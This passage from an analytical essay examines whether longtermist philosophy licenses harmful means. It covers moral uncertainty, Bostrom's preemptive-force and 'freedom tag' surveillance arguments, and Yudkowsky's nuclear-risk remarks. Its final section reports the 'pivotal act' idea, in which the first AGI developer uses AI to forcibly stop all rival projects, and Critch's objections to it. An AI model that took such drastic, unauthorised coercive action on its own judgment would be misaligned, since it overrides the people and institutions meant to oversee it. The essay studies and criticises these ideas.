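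He gets a different answer if the second view also treats killing as at least twice as bad as failing to save, because the weighted loss then rises to at least 166 million. But with Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, killing would have to be more than a hundred million times as bad as failing to save to change the answer. Greaves and Ord described the underlying effect in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017). As the number of lives at stake grows, this method pushes people towards the choice that the total view and certain closely related views favour, even if they think those views are probably wrong.

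Other methods avoid this. Bostrom once suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Total utilitarians with 1 per cent of the seats might win some funding for asteroid detection, but they would be unlikely to persuade the other delegates to agree to a massacre. Balwit's wording, about actions that are "robustly good" on multiple views, is closer to the parliament than to the weighted sum. So moral uncertainty can restrain a longtermist, provided that the method for handling it doesn't let whichever theory assigns the largest values decide the outcome.

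### What Ord and MacAskill say about harmful means

Ord and MacAskill have both rejected harmful means in books written for the general public. In *The Precipice*, Ord tells readers not to act without integrity when working on existential risk. He says that people feel licensed to do whatever it takes when something immensely important is at stake and others are slow to act, and that "we must never give in to such temptation". He adds that one person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause.

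In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that naive calculations that justify a harmful action by its good consequences are, in practice, almost never correct. He adds that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. After FTX collapsed, he cited these passages as evidence that he had already warned against this kind of reasoning.

Torres should have addressed these statements in the New Statesman article, since both books were already out and both discuss the article's question. The statements are also firmer than anything in the academic papers. Ord says "never", and MacAskill denies the third premise and doubts the fourth.

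Still, these passages are not a full answer. Ord appeals to a consequence, damage to the cause, and a president acting in secret might think that reason didn't apply to him. Ord is also writing about integrity in general and doesn't discuss killing in that passage. MacAskill says "almost never" of the calculations and "plausibly" of the constraint. A philosopher who is uncertain between moral theories ought to qualify his claims this way, but the wording leaves room for an exception. Neither says what he would do if humanity's survival really depended on a terrible act.

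Balwit also argues from longtermists' character. She says they often came to the field because they wanted to reduce suffering, that many of them give to charity or avoid meat for the sake of animals, and that they are "unusually careful not to cause harm". That may well be true of her colleagues, but she recognises that it doesn't cover future longtermists, and asks whether anything in the philosophy would restrain them. She answers that longtermists themselves have written about the dangers of fanaticism and of relying too heavily on expected value, and that several major longtermist organisations tell readers on their websites not to cause harm even for good ends. She leaves open whether longtermism is more likely than other ideologies to lead people into atrocity.

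On the other side, Torres cites Singer, who wrote that viewing current problems through the lens of longtermism can shrink them to almost nothing while "providing a rationale for doing almost anything" to improve humanity's odds of surviving and spreading beyond Earth. His concern is notable because he is a utilitarian. But he credits Torres with the point, so his statement is a well-known philosopher's endorsement of the argument rather than a second piece of evidence for it.

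### Constraints that give way

For critics, a better reply than doubting these authors' sincerity is to point out that many people who believe in constraints think they give way when enough is at stake. Robert Nozick, who popularised the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether constraints are absolute or may be broken to avert "catastrophic moral horror". Philosophers now call the second view threshold deontology. On this view, the surgeon may not kill one person to save five, but might have to if it would save a million.

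Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) applies the idea to Britain's bombing of German cities. Walzer, who defended civilians' rights in war, thought Britain could justify the bombing while a Nazi victory seemed imminent, although it meant deliberately killing people who had a right not to be killed. He called this threat a "supreme emergency" and held that the bombing became indefensible once it had passed, years before the destruction of Dresden. He reached this view without estimating the number of future people.

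Extinction would seem to be a supreme emergency if anything is. And if a threshold depends on how many lives an act would save, the estimates of future lives in longtermist writing are large enough to meet almost any threshold. Suppose killing is permissible only when it saves at least 1,000 people for each one killed. The president's attack saves about 120 people for each one killed if there are 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, which is below the threshold, but about 12 billion if there are 10<sup>24</sup>. A longtermist who combines a threshold of this kind with the largest estimates therefore has a constraint that permits the attack even when the threat is one in a million, so the defence that longtermists can accept side constraints does not help much.

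Greaves and MacAskill come close to this problem when their paper moves from value to obligation. In the 2021 version, they argue that one ought to choose an option close to the best if a very great deal of value is at stake, no serious side constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They claim that the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions. The argument applies to a foundation choosing between AI safety and bed nets, since neither choice breaks a constraint against killing. It does not apply to the president, because no constraint is more serious than the one against mass killing. Their argument about value doesn't cover the attack either, because it leaves out harmful options.

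The 2019 version was less careful. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the same institute, examined it in *Staking Our Future* (2019) and called its central assumption the Stakes Principle. According to this principle, when the stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives (permissions to favour one's own life and projects) tend to be insignificant in comparison, so people ought simply to do what is best. This is close to the third premise, but limited to cases where a great deal of value is at stake. It is better evidence for Torres's charge than the sentence about ignoring the first hundred years, even though in that version Greaves and MacAskill also set aside options that did significant harm in the short term.

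Mogensen argues that we have strong grounds for rejecting the principle. He adds an objection based on what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Small changes today affect who meets whom and when they conceive, so nearly everyone alive in a few centuries will owe their existence to choices we make now. If we choose a policy that makes the future better, most of the people who enjoy it would otherwise never have existed, so they would not have been worse off without it. Mogensen thinks non-consequentialists can therefore plausibly deny that they owe it to anyone to make the future as good as possible, however large the difference in value.

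Greaves and MacAskill added a condition about side constraints that removed the obligation to override them, but they did not say what to do when a serious constraint and enormous stakes conflict. They think high stakes create obligations partly because a moral theory seems implausible if it ignores how much is at stake. The same thought leads many people to accept thresholds above which the stakes can override a constraint. So the revised argument does not support the president, but a reader could extend it to him by adding little.

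### Whose claims count towards the threshold

A defender of constraints can resist the extension by narrowing the conditions under which a threshold applies. Walzer required the danger to be imminent as well as terrible, and a one-in-a-million chance is far from imminent. A threshold could also depend on how much each individual stands to lose. Emma Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) is about whom to help and doesn't discuss attacks on anyone, but her method suggests how this would work. Like Heikkinen, she considers views on which small benefits to different people can't be added up. She argues that on such views people have only very weak claims to the projects longtermists use to lower extinction risk, because each person gains so little in expectation.

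This reasoning rules out the killing in Häggström's story. Each person in Germany would almost certainly die, while each person elsewhere would be spared a one-in-a-million chance of death, the same risk as the 35-mile bicycle ride in Greaves and MacAskill's example. Nobody can reasonably ask to have a stranger killed to avoid a risk that small, however many people ask. The people who might never be born have at most a weak claim, and on many views none. But the same reasoning also weakens the case for spending public money on small reductions in extinction risk, which is why the longtermist literature has treated it mainly as an objection.

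Constraints face another difficulty over the long run. In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), MacAskill and Mogensen consider someone who drives to the shops. The trip delays other drivers and so changes which children are born, and over the centuries those children and their descendants will cause some deaths and prevent others. Suppose that the trip will in expectation cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000. A consequentialist can ignore these effects because they cancel out. But a person who thinks that causing a death is twice as bad as preventing one is good must count the 1,000 deaths caused as 2,000, which leaves a net loss of 1,000. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything else they do, so they should stay at home and do as little as possible.

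MacAskill and Mogensen regard that conclusion as absurd, and suggest that non-consequentialists may have to accept a demanding duty to benefit the long-term future to escape it. Charlotte Unruh defends the constraint in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). The dispute is about remote deaths caused through many other people's choices. It gives no reason to drop the constraint against killing people directly, and the president's missiles would kill 84 million people directly. But a leading longtermist has treated ordinary beliefs about harming as a problem to solve, and a reader who took only that from MacAskill and Mogensen's paper might trust those beliefs less.

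### Häggström on the use of his example

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed in *All of Olle Häggström's Comments + Replies*, Häggström says that Torres has repeatedly cited him in a way "set up to give the misleading impression" that he shares Torres's opposition to longtermism. He adds that they discussed this extensively in 2020 and that Torres showed no sympathy for his complaints. Balwit also writes that Häggström resents the selective quotation.

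Torres did disclose in Aeon that Häggström "perplexingly" tends otherwise to speak favourably of longtermism. But Häggström's position is perplexing only to someone who assumes that longtermists must accept the third premise, and he had explained in the same book why he didn't. A reader who saw the president's reasoning without that explanation would naturally take Häggström for an opponent of longtermism.

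Häggström's example is no weaker for coming from a longtermist, and Torres is free to draw a different lesson from it. Balwit is also right that it shows a sympathetic writer raised the danger years before Torres's articles. But Häggström added the restraint himself, and a president who had read only Bostrom's calculation would not find it there.

Häggström has since become less interested in the calculation. His 2025 paper says that longtermism has much in its favour, but that he now considers it "an impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI, since he thinks the technology might kill everyone by 2030. He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. Even 10 per cent of eight billion people is 800 million, which is reason enough to act without counting anyone unborn. It is also almost ten times the population of Germany, so at that level of risk a consequentialist could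 justify a massacre by counting only living people. Häggström doesn't treat expected value as decisive even when it counts against an action. He says that 8,000 expected deaths must weigh very seriously against releasing an AI model, but he isn't prepared to call the release morally prohibited on that calculation alone.

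## Bostrom on preemptive force and global surveillance

Passages in two of Bostrom's papers discuss harmful means directly, so they can't be defended by saying that he only ranks outcomes. Near the end of his 2002 paper, which also contains the "mere ripples" remark, he advises keeping a "last-resort readiness for preemptive action" against other countries. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a world in which everybody has to wear a camera around the neck.

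### Attacking a country to stop a technology

Bostrom argues in 2002 that agreement among states is slow and often impossible, so a powerful nation or a coalition may need to act alone. In his example, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can build many kinds of structures atom by atom. Someone with an assembler could make microscopic robots that copy themselves and destroy the biosphere, and designs for these robots may already be on the internet. Defences are much harder to build. Most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too, and eventually a hate group or a lone psychopath will release the robots.

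Bostrom wants states to agree on temporary limits and thorough monitoring, which need not amount to a ban. Participating states would pressure any country that refused to join, and if all persuasion failed, they would have to use or threaten force. He writes that the need to prevent the destruction of humankind overrides the usual prohibition on violating sovereignty, and that striking in such a case is "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". He is therefore claiming that harmful means are permitted in such a case, and even required.

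Bostrom sets several conditions for a preemptive attack. Failing to act must carry a high probability of existential catastrophe, persuasion must have failed, and the attack must be no greater than necessary to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. He adds that it may be right to compensate the people of the country attacked, since many of them will bear little or no responsibility for what their leaders did. So he knows the attack would hurt innocent people, but he doesn't say how many innocent deaths would be too many. Limiting the attack to what is necessary rules out gratuitous killing, but it would allow destroying a city if nothing less would stop the robots.

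Bostrom doesn't warn in this part of the paper that a government might be mistaken about the danger or invent one. In a footnote to the next part, though, he says that dictatorships could use surveillance, and he recommends that citizens be able to monitor the agencies that watch them. He also wants security policy to move gradually from unilateral strength towards an international system that can prevent arms races.

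### What he adds to self-defence

International lawyers often trace the rule on striking first in self-defence to 1837, when a British force crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that such a raid was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The United Nations Charter mentions self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs", though many lawyers think a state may strike first when an attack is about to begin.

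Bostrom keeps the requirements that force be a last resort and no greater than necessary, but drops the requirement that an attack be imminent. The country in his scenario has attacked nobody and may not want to. It plans to build a machine, and the danger comes mainly from other people who may later get hold of one. Walzer's test in *Just and Unjust Wars* for striking first also requires a manifest intent to injure, which this country lacks.

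Bostrom counts a decision to develop the technology without enough regulation as "an act of aggression". He says it puts the rest of the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. Such missiles would probably kill fewer people than the comparison suggests, because most of the Earth is sea or thinly populated land. The average is about 16 people per square kilometre, so a warhead that killed everyone within seven kilometres would kill about 2,400 people on average, and five warheads would kill about 12,000. Adding 1.5 in a million to the risk of extinction would cause as many expected deaths, even counting only people now alive. Bostrom wouldn't support an attack over so small a risk, since he requires a high probability of catastrophe. But a government that relied only on the comparison could classify much research as aggression.

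There is a good reason to relax the rule about imminence in a case like Bostrom's. We normally wait until a threat is imminent because that leaves time for other remedies, but if someone is about to publish instructions for a plague, the last chance to stop them comes before they publish, even if the first death is a year away. The argument doesn't depend on longtermism, because the robots would kill everyone alive, and many people who give no weight to future generations would accept an attack if they were sure of the facts.

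Probably no one could be sure of the danger beforehand. Bostrom says that waiting for a visible demonstration of it is "decidedly not an option", because the demonstration might itself be the end. The evidence for attacking would then be a forecast about a machine that nobody had yet misused, and the government making the forecast might be the one that wanted to attack. A year after his paper appeared, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, citing weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors found no stockpiles. Whether Iraq had such weapons was a much easier question than the one in Bostrom's example, because the weapons were familiar and inspectors had been in the country for months before the invasion.

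An attack can also make the danger worse. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop it from producing material for a bomb. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and more determined weapons programme.

In a footnote to his 2019 paper, Bostrom describes another problem, the "unilateralist's curse", though he doesn't apply it to preemptive war. When many people can each take a step alone, someone is likely to take it even if it is very unwise, because only one of them has to misjudge it. Suppose ten countries could attack a laboratory, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that at least one of them attacks is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent.

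The 2002 passage therefore endorses a harmful means under certain conditions. Those conditions would be reasonable if someone could check them, but in practice the state that wanted to attack would decide whether they were met.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

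Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is the present one, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, so there are always a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

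Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so the hypothesis is not limited to existential catastrophes. He chose this threshold because he thinks that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions. He also notes that 15 per cent is more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. A disaster only a few times the size of his "ripples" can therefore be a reason to change how the world is governed.

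He distinguishes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | Whichever nuclear power strikes first survives almost unharmed |
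| 2b | A great many people each have a reason to do slight damage | Emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even cautious people miss | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" |

Bostrom also illustrates hidden dangers with American scientists' miscalculation of the 1954 Castle Bravo test. They expected the bomb to produce 6 megatons, but it produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the yield. He thinks the world was lucky that the error was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

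Bostrom's most developed example is a bomb made of glass and metal. He imagines governments closing physics departments, confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes, and perhaps executing people on the spot for having banned materials. He writes, "That is the optimistic scenario." In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. He is predicting what frightened governments would do, not recommending it, but a critic could make the line about optimism look very bad by quoting it alone.

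### Why the argument leads to policing and world governance

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much better policing, and much stronger global governance. He rejects a general halt to technology because he thinks it is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would stagnate permanently. He favours slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but says this can't help for long if defence stays harder than attack.

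Changing people's motives does little to reduce the risk from a bomb that anyone can build. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such a weapon, might lower the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose 1,000 people would use a new weapon, and the unknown number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Cutting the 1,000 people to 500 prevents the disaster only if it takes more than 500 attacks. The chance of that is about 10 per cent if the probability within each range is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

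He also finds that secrecy, control of materials and deterrence are useful but incomplete. Other scientists rediscover secrets, some dangerous ingredients are everywhere, and threats don't deter people who are ready to die. So he turns to policing that can stop almost any individual, and to a world authority that can stop states. He thinks a few vulnerabilities need only one of these and some need both. Policing alone would not prevent a nuclear first strike, and he says giving states more control over their citizens might even make nuclear wars more likely.

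### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates what intensive policing could look like with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously send encrypted video and sound to computers. Software looks for suspicious activity and passes it to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people check on the officers. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the name is Orwellian on purpose, to remind readers of all the ways someone could use such a system.

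Bostrom supposes, without making an estimate, that the cost of the tag might fall to about $140 per person per year. He says that monitoring everyone would then take less than 1 per cent of world output. Monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.1 trillion, which was roughly 0.8 per cent of world output adjusted for price differences between countries, but 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

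He also discusses locking people up before they have done anything. A state without universal monitoring might imprison anyone who, on unreliable evidence, seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. In the story about easy bombs, he expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At those rates, a world of eight billion would have at least 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent prisoners.

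Here again Bostrom describes what the public would want without saying that the public would be right. In footnotes he suggests milder measures, such as keeping suspects away from dangerous equipment or making only people on a list wear the tag. But he doesn't say that jailing the innocent would wrong them, though a philosopher who mentions the policy might be expected to.

### What Bostrom concludes

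Bostrom writes that he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against more surveillance and global governance. He claims that the hypothesis gives people a *pro tanto* reason to support them, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. He adds that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks until late in the paper because, he explains, readers already know them, and he warns readers not to conclude that he thinks the drawbacks are minor.

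Bostrom's practical advice is much more modest than the "freedom tag". He suggests starting with background checks in some biology laboratories, better tracking of key materials, protection for whistleblowers and a stronger treaty against biological weapons.

A commenter under the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further in Bostrom's defence, saying he claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary if someone discovered a way to kill billions of people with a single release of a disease. This accurately describes one passage, but Bostrom also argues that a surveillance system would take years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before the system was needed. In some scenarios, then, states would have to build it before they knew of any such discovery.

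Bostrom suggests that one option is to build the surveillance system but leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. He hopes that technical safeguards could reduce the risk, for example by requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone uses the system. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. But even if the system made totalitarianism more likely overall, he writes, "it might be worth accepting that risk".

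Bostrom explores the proposal and gives a reason for it, but he doesn't recommend that anyone adopt it. His reason applies even before anyone finds a black ball, though. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson describes the paper as one of several in which Bostrom points out problems that more governance could help with. Hanson is wary of relying on governance too much. Bostrom partly answers this concern in his disclaimer, where he admits that he left out strong considerations. But the paper still contains a detailed case for surveillance and only a few paragraphs against it.

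Bostrom later presented the idea to a wider public on Sam Harris's podcast and at the TED conference, both in 2019, and a German publisher released it as a short book in 2020. Critics complain that in the interviews he treated turnkey totalitarianism as central rather than as one hypothetical answer. In 2021 he and Matthew van der Merwe adapted the paper for Aeon. They kept its advice that anyone able to influence policing or global governance on the largest scale should consider that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to make civilisation safe. He does not appear to have called on any government to introduce the tag.

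### Torres's reading

Torres writes in Current Affairs that Bostrom has "literally argued" that preemptive violence and a global surveillance system should remain options for realising "our potential". The part about options is about right for surveillance. If anything, it understates Bostrom's position on force, which he calls a duty in the extreme case in his 2002 paper.

Torres describes the purpose less accurately. Bostrom justifies force by the need to prevent the destruction of humankind, and he justifies surveillance by disasters that need not threaten humanity's long-term potential. Torres could answer that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes a future in which people live on but never become posthuman. A government that took the definition literally might consider a worldwide ban on advanced technology a catastrophe and use force to prevent it. Bostrom's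 example doesn't support using force for that purpose, but he doesn't rule it out.

Bostrom is also willing to override countries that object to surveillance. He writes that if one malicious person could kill billions with a disease, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because it "values personal freedom too highly", would be like a failed state that shelters pirates. He says that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower could in theory be enough if it were so dominant that it could impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency, even if those measures were not fully legitimate. He is describing what would satisfy one requirement, and says legitimacy may be desirable for other reasons. Still, the scheme would rest on the same threat of force that he defended in 2002, and Torres could have made more of this.

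Belfield replies to Torres that longtermists aren't committed to the proposal and that he wouldn't endorse it himself. He thinks Bostrom is worried about the wrong people. The main dangers so far, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, have come from armed forces and large companies, and Belfield expects the same of new biotechnology and AI. He concludes that the benefits of watching every individual would be too small to outweigh the drawbacks.

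This is a good objection to building the system now, but a weaker one to the hypothesis, which is about technologies that would give individuals a power they don't yet have. Bostrom points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Belfield does consider a world in which anyone with a microwave could make a nuclear bomb, but there he relies on his general replies to objections to consequentialism.

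### Totalitarianism as an existential risk

A longtermist has another reason to reject the tag, because a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". In a footnote, he imagines rulers with an AI police force and robot workers, who could kill much of their population without fear of revolt or economic collapse. He thinks such rulers would often have less reason to kill, since they would already be secure and rich.

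In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for a book that Bostrom co-edited. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He thought that world government made this more likely, because no free country would be left to show people an alternative. His figure is a guess, but it concerns the kind of institution Bostrom's argument supports.

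How this risk affects the argument depends on which disaster the system would prevent. Suppose the system removes a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 1.2 billion people, after which humanity fully recovers. That saves 120 million lives in expectation. Suppose it also creates a 1 per cent chance of a permanent tyranny that makes all future lives 1 per cent worse. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the expected loss is 10<sup>16</sup> × 0.01 × 0.01, equivalent to 10<sup>12</sup> lives, or more than 8,000 times what the system saves.

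A strong longtermist who trusted these numbers would refuse to build the system, while someone who counted only living people might well build it. But if the disaster would kill everyone, removing a 10 per cent chance of it is worth 10<sup>15</sup> future lives, and the longtermist would accept the risk of tyranny. The objection is therefore strongest against the version of the hypothesis that Bostrom chose to defend, in which civilisation may recover, and much weaker if the technology threatens extinction.

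Neither calculation accounts for the rights of the people wearing the tags. Forcing everyone to wear one under threat of arrest is coercion, which makes it a harmful means even if the government never abuses it. Someone who believes in a side constraint against coercing innocent people can object to the tag without estimating the chance of tyranny, though many who hold that constraint would set it aside to prevent the loss of whole cities.

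Nobody could check in advance whether the world was vulnerable enough to need such a system. People can sometimes see that a particular technology is becoming dangerous, and Bostrom's proposals for biology laboratories respond to such evidence. But he wants the wider system for dangers that may give little or no warning, so its supporters could never identify the catastrophic technology that justified it, nor could its opponents ever prove that no such technology was possible.

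Bostrom's argument supports letting the police suppress only acts that a very large majority of the population, and of its powerful groups, strongly condemns. Citizens could check whether a law meets that standard by voting or by opinion polls, but they would find it much harder to check how the tags' cameras are used, because a tag that can detect someone building a bomb can also detect someone organising a strike.

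## AI risk writers on casualties and drastic action

Unlike Bostrom, whose case for surveillance concerns technologies that nobody has invented, Yudkowsky writes about existing companies and a disaster he expects soon. He thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. A 2023 TIME profile reported that he put the chance of extinction at 99 per cent.

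Someone who expects everyone now alive to die doesn't need Bostrom's enormous numbers of future people to see a reason to act. This difference matters when critics compare Yudkowsky's statements with Bostrom's, but it doesn't excuse all of Yudkowsky's.

### The remark about survivors

In his March 2023 *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, Yudkowsky argued that governments should halt large AI training runs everywhere and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wanted diplomats to make preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange".

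At the start of April, three days after the article appeared, someone on Twitter told Yudkowsky that he had "gestured at nuclear risk" and asked how many people were "allowed to die to prevent AGI". Yudkowsky replied that enough people would have to survive, living near one another, "to form a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", and that they would need a lasting source of food. If so, he wrote, humanity would still have "a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the reply because he worried that some people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike.

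Torres quoted Yudkowsky's reply in full in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023). Torres took estimates of the smallest viable population, which run from 150 to 40,000 people, and subtracted the larger figure from the 8,054,000,000 people then alive. Torres concluded that Yudkowsky was arguing that more than eight billion people should be "allowed" to die. The subtraction ignores the reply's phrase "with room to spare", but this makes little difference, because more than eight billion people would still be dead if there were a hundred times as many survivors, or four million.

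Torres's figure is a fair estimate of the maximum number of deaths consistent with the reply, but Yudkowsky wasn't arguing that so many people should die. Similarly, a father who says he would give up everything he owns to save his son isn't proposing to become poor. The figure is also well above the death toll scientists expect from a nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and the resulting famine, could kill more than five billion people.

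Taken on its own, the reply is the same value claim as Parfit's, that a war with survivors is much better than extinction. But Yudkowsky was asked how many people were "allowed" to die, and he answered without objecting to the word, so his reply is also a permission claim, with almost no upper limit on the deaths. It would let governments expose billions of people to the risk that another state will kill them in retaliation. Most people would consider that worse than leaving marsh fever untreated but not as bad as infecting the villagers.

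### Counting only people now alive

In the *Time* article, Yudkowsky writes that if governments adopted his policy, he and his partner would hold each other and say there was now a chance "that maybe Nina will live". Nina was a little girl who had just lost a tooth. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) likewise calls human extinction the default consequence of creating artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

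The table shows what this reasoning implies if only people alive today count. It assumes that a worldwide halt would completely remove the danger from AI but might start a nuclear war that killed five billion of the world's eight billion people.

| Chance that AI kills everyone without a halt | Expected deaths without a halt | Chance of war at which the halt stops saving lives |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 7.9 billion | none: even a certain war would kill fewer |
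| 10 per cent | 800 million | 16 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 80 million | 1.6 per cent |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 1.6 in a million |

Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger and only counted deaths could accept a serious risk of nuclear war without giving any weight to the far future. The disagreement is then mostly about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In a 2025 article, Torres compares Yudkowsky's estimate of above 95 per cent with Ord's of about one in ten over the next hundred years. On Ord's figure, a halt to AI development that carried a 20 per cent risk of such a war would be expected to kill more people than it saved. Critics on the forums where Yudkowsky publishes have similarly objected that nobody has the evidence for near-certainty.

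Yudkowsky's remark about survivors goes further than the table supports. If AI has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 1 per cent chance of killing no one, the expected number of survivors is 80 million. Someone who counted only living people would therefore prefer that risk to a war that left fewer than 80 million survivors. To accept a war that left only four million, they would have to be more than 99.95 per cent sure that AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky may be that sure. If he isn't, the remark depends on what the survivors' descendants might do, which is the reason he gave when he mentioned the stars.

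He has since made a starker statement. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), also by Torres, quotes a conversation in which he imagines that "sacrificing all of humanity" is the only reliable way to create godlike superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. He says, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." Torres reports that he also said people don't face this choice. It is close to the reverse of the one he campaigns about, since he expects the AI that companies are now building to be worthless as a successor. Still, by saying he would make the trade, he goes beyond ranking the outcomes and makes a permission claim that covers the sacrifice of all humanity.

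The same article quotes a 2024 MIRI report saying that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic and squander a great deal of potential. Yudkowsky and his colleagues therefore share much of Bostrom's idea of a good future. Their case for a halt doesn't depend on that idea, but some of Yudkowsky's answers about how much the world should sacrifice do.

### The pivotal act

Before he turned to treaties, Yudkowsky expected the rescue to come from whoever built AGI first. In *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism posted in June 2022, he argued that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, and that a developer who builds only a weak, safe system doesn't stop them. He concluded that while few groups have AGI, one of them must use it for a "pivotal act", a single large task that prevents everyone else from building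 an AI that destroys the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the processors on which companies train AI. He uses it to indicate how much power a real pivotal act would take, which he thinks it mildly overestimates. In the sentence after the example, he says he doesn't think anyone should actually do this with a powerful AGI, because the task would be needlessly difficult to make safe. The example sounds like a plan for worldwide sabotage when read by itself, but quoting it as a proposal misrepresents him.

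But Yudkowsky writes that all known pivotal acts lie outside the "Overton window", the range of policies that people can advocate in public without seeming extreme, and that he chose a stand-in he could truthfully deny supporting. He is therefore asserting that the first developers "must" carry out some drastic act while declining to name one he favours. He states this as a duty, which also makes it a claim that such an act is permissible. A pivotal act need not hurt anyone, since the term also covers making people much more intelligent. But forcibly stopping every other AI project would at least be coercion, by a group that nobody had authorised.

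In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also says that if someone could build an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, "I'll take it". He is explaining how little he asks of AI safety research, since he expects that AGI built with present methods will almost certainly kill everyone. If he is right, accepting that risk would improve humanity's chances of survival. But the developers would be imposing it on everyone without their consent, relying on their own judgment that everyone would otherwise die.

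### Objections from inside the field

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI, had criticized the idea about seven weeks earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He wrote that he had heard dozens of people argue that the first group with safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. Some were joking or half joking, but at least a dozen were serious and told him, when pressed, that it was the only morally right thing to do.

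Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets unsafe projects continue, one of them probably will. He denies that the first developer must therefore attack the rest. He argues that a company on the way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can help bring in regulation. He thinks people who argue for a pivotal act wrongly assume that the technologists have to do everything themselves.

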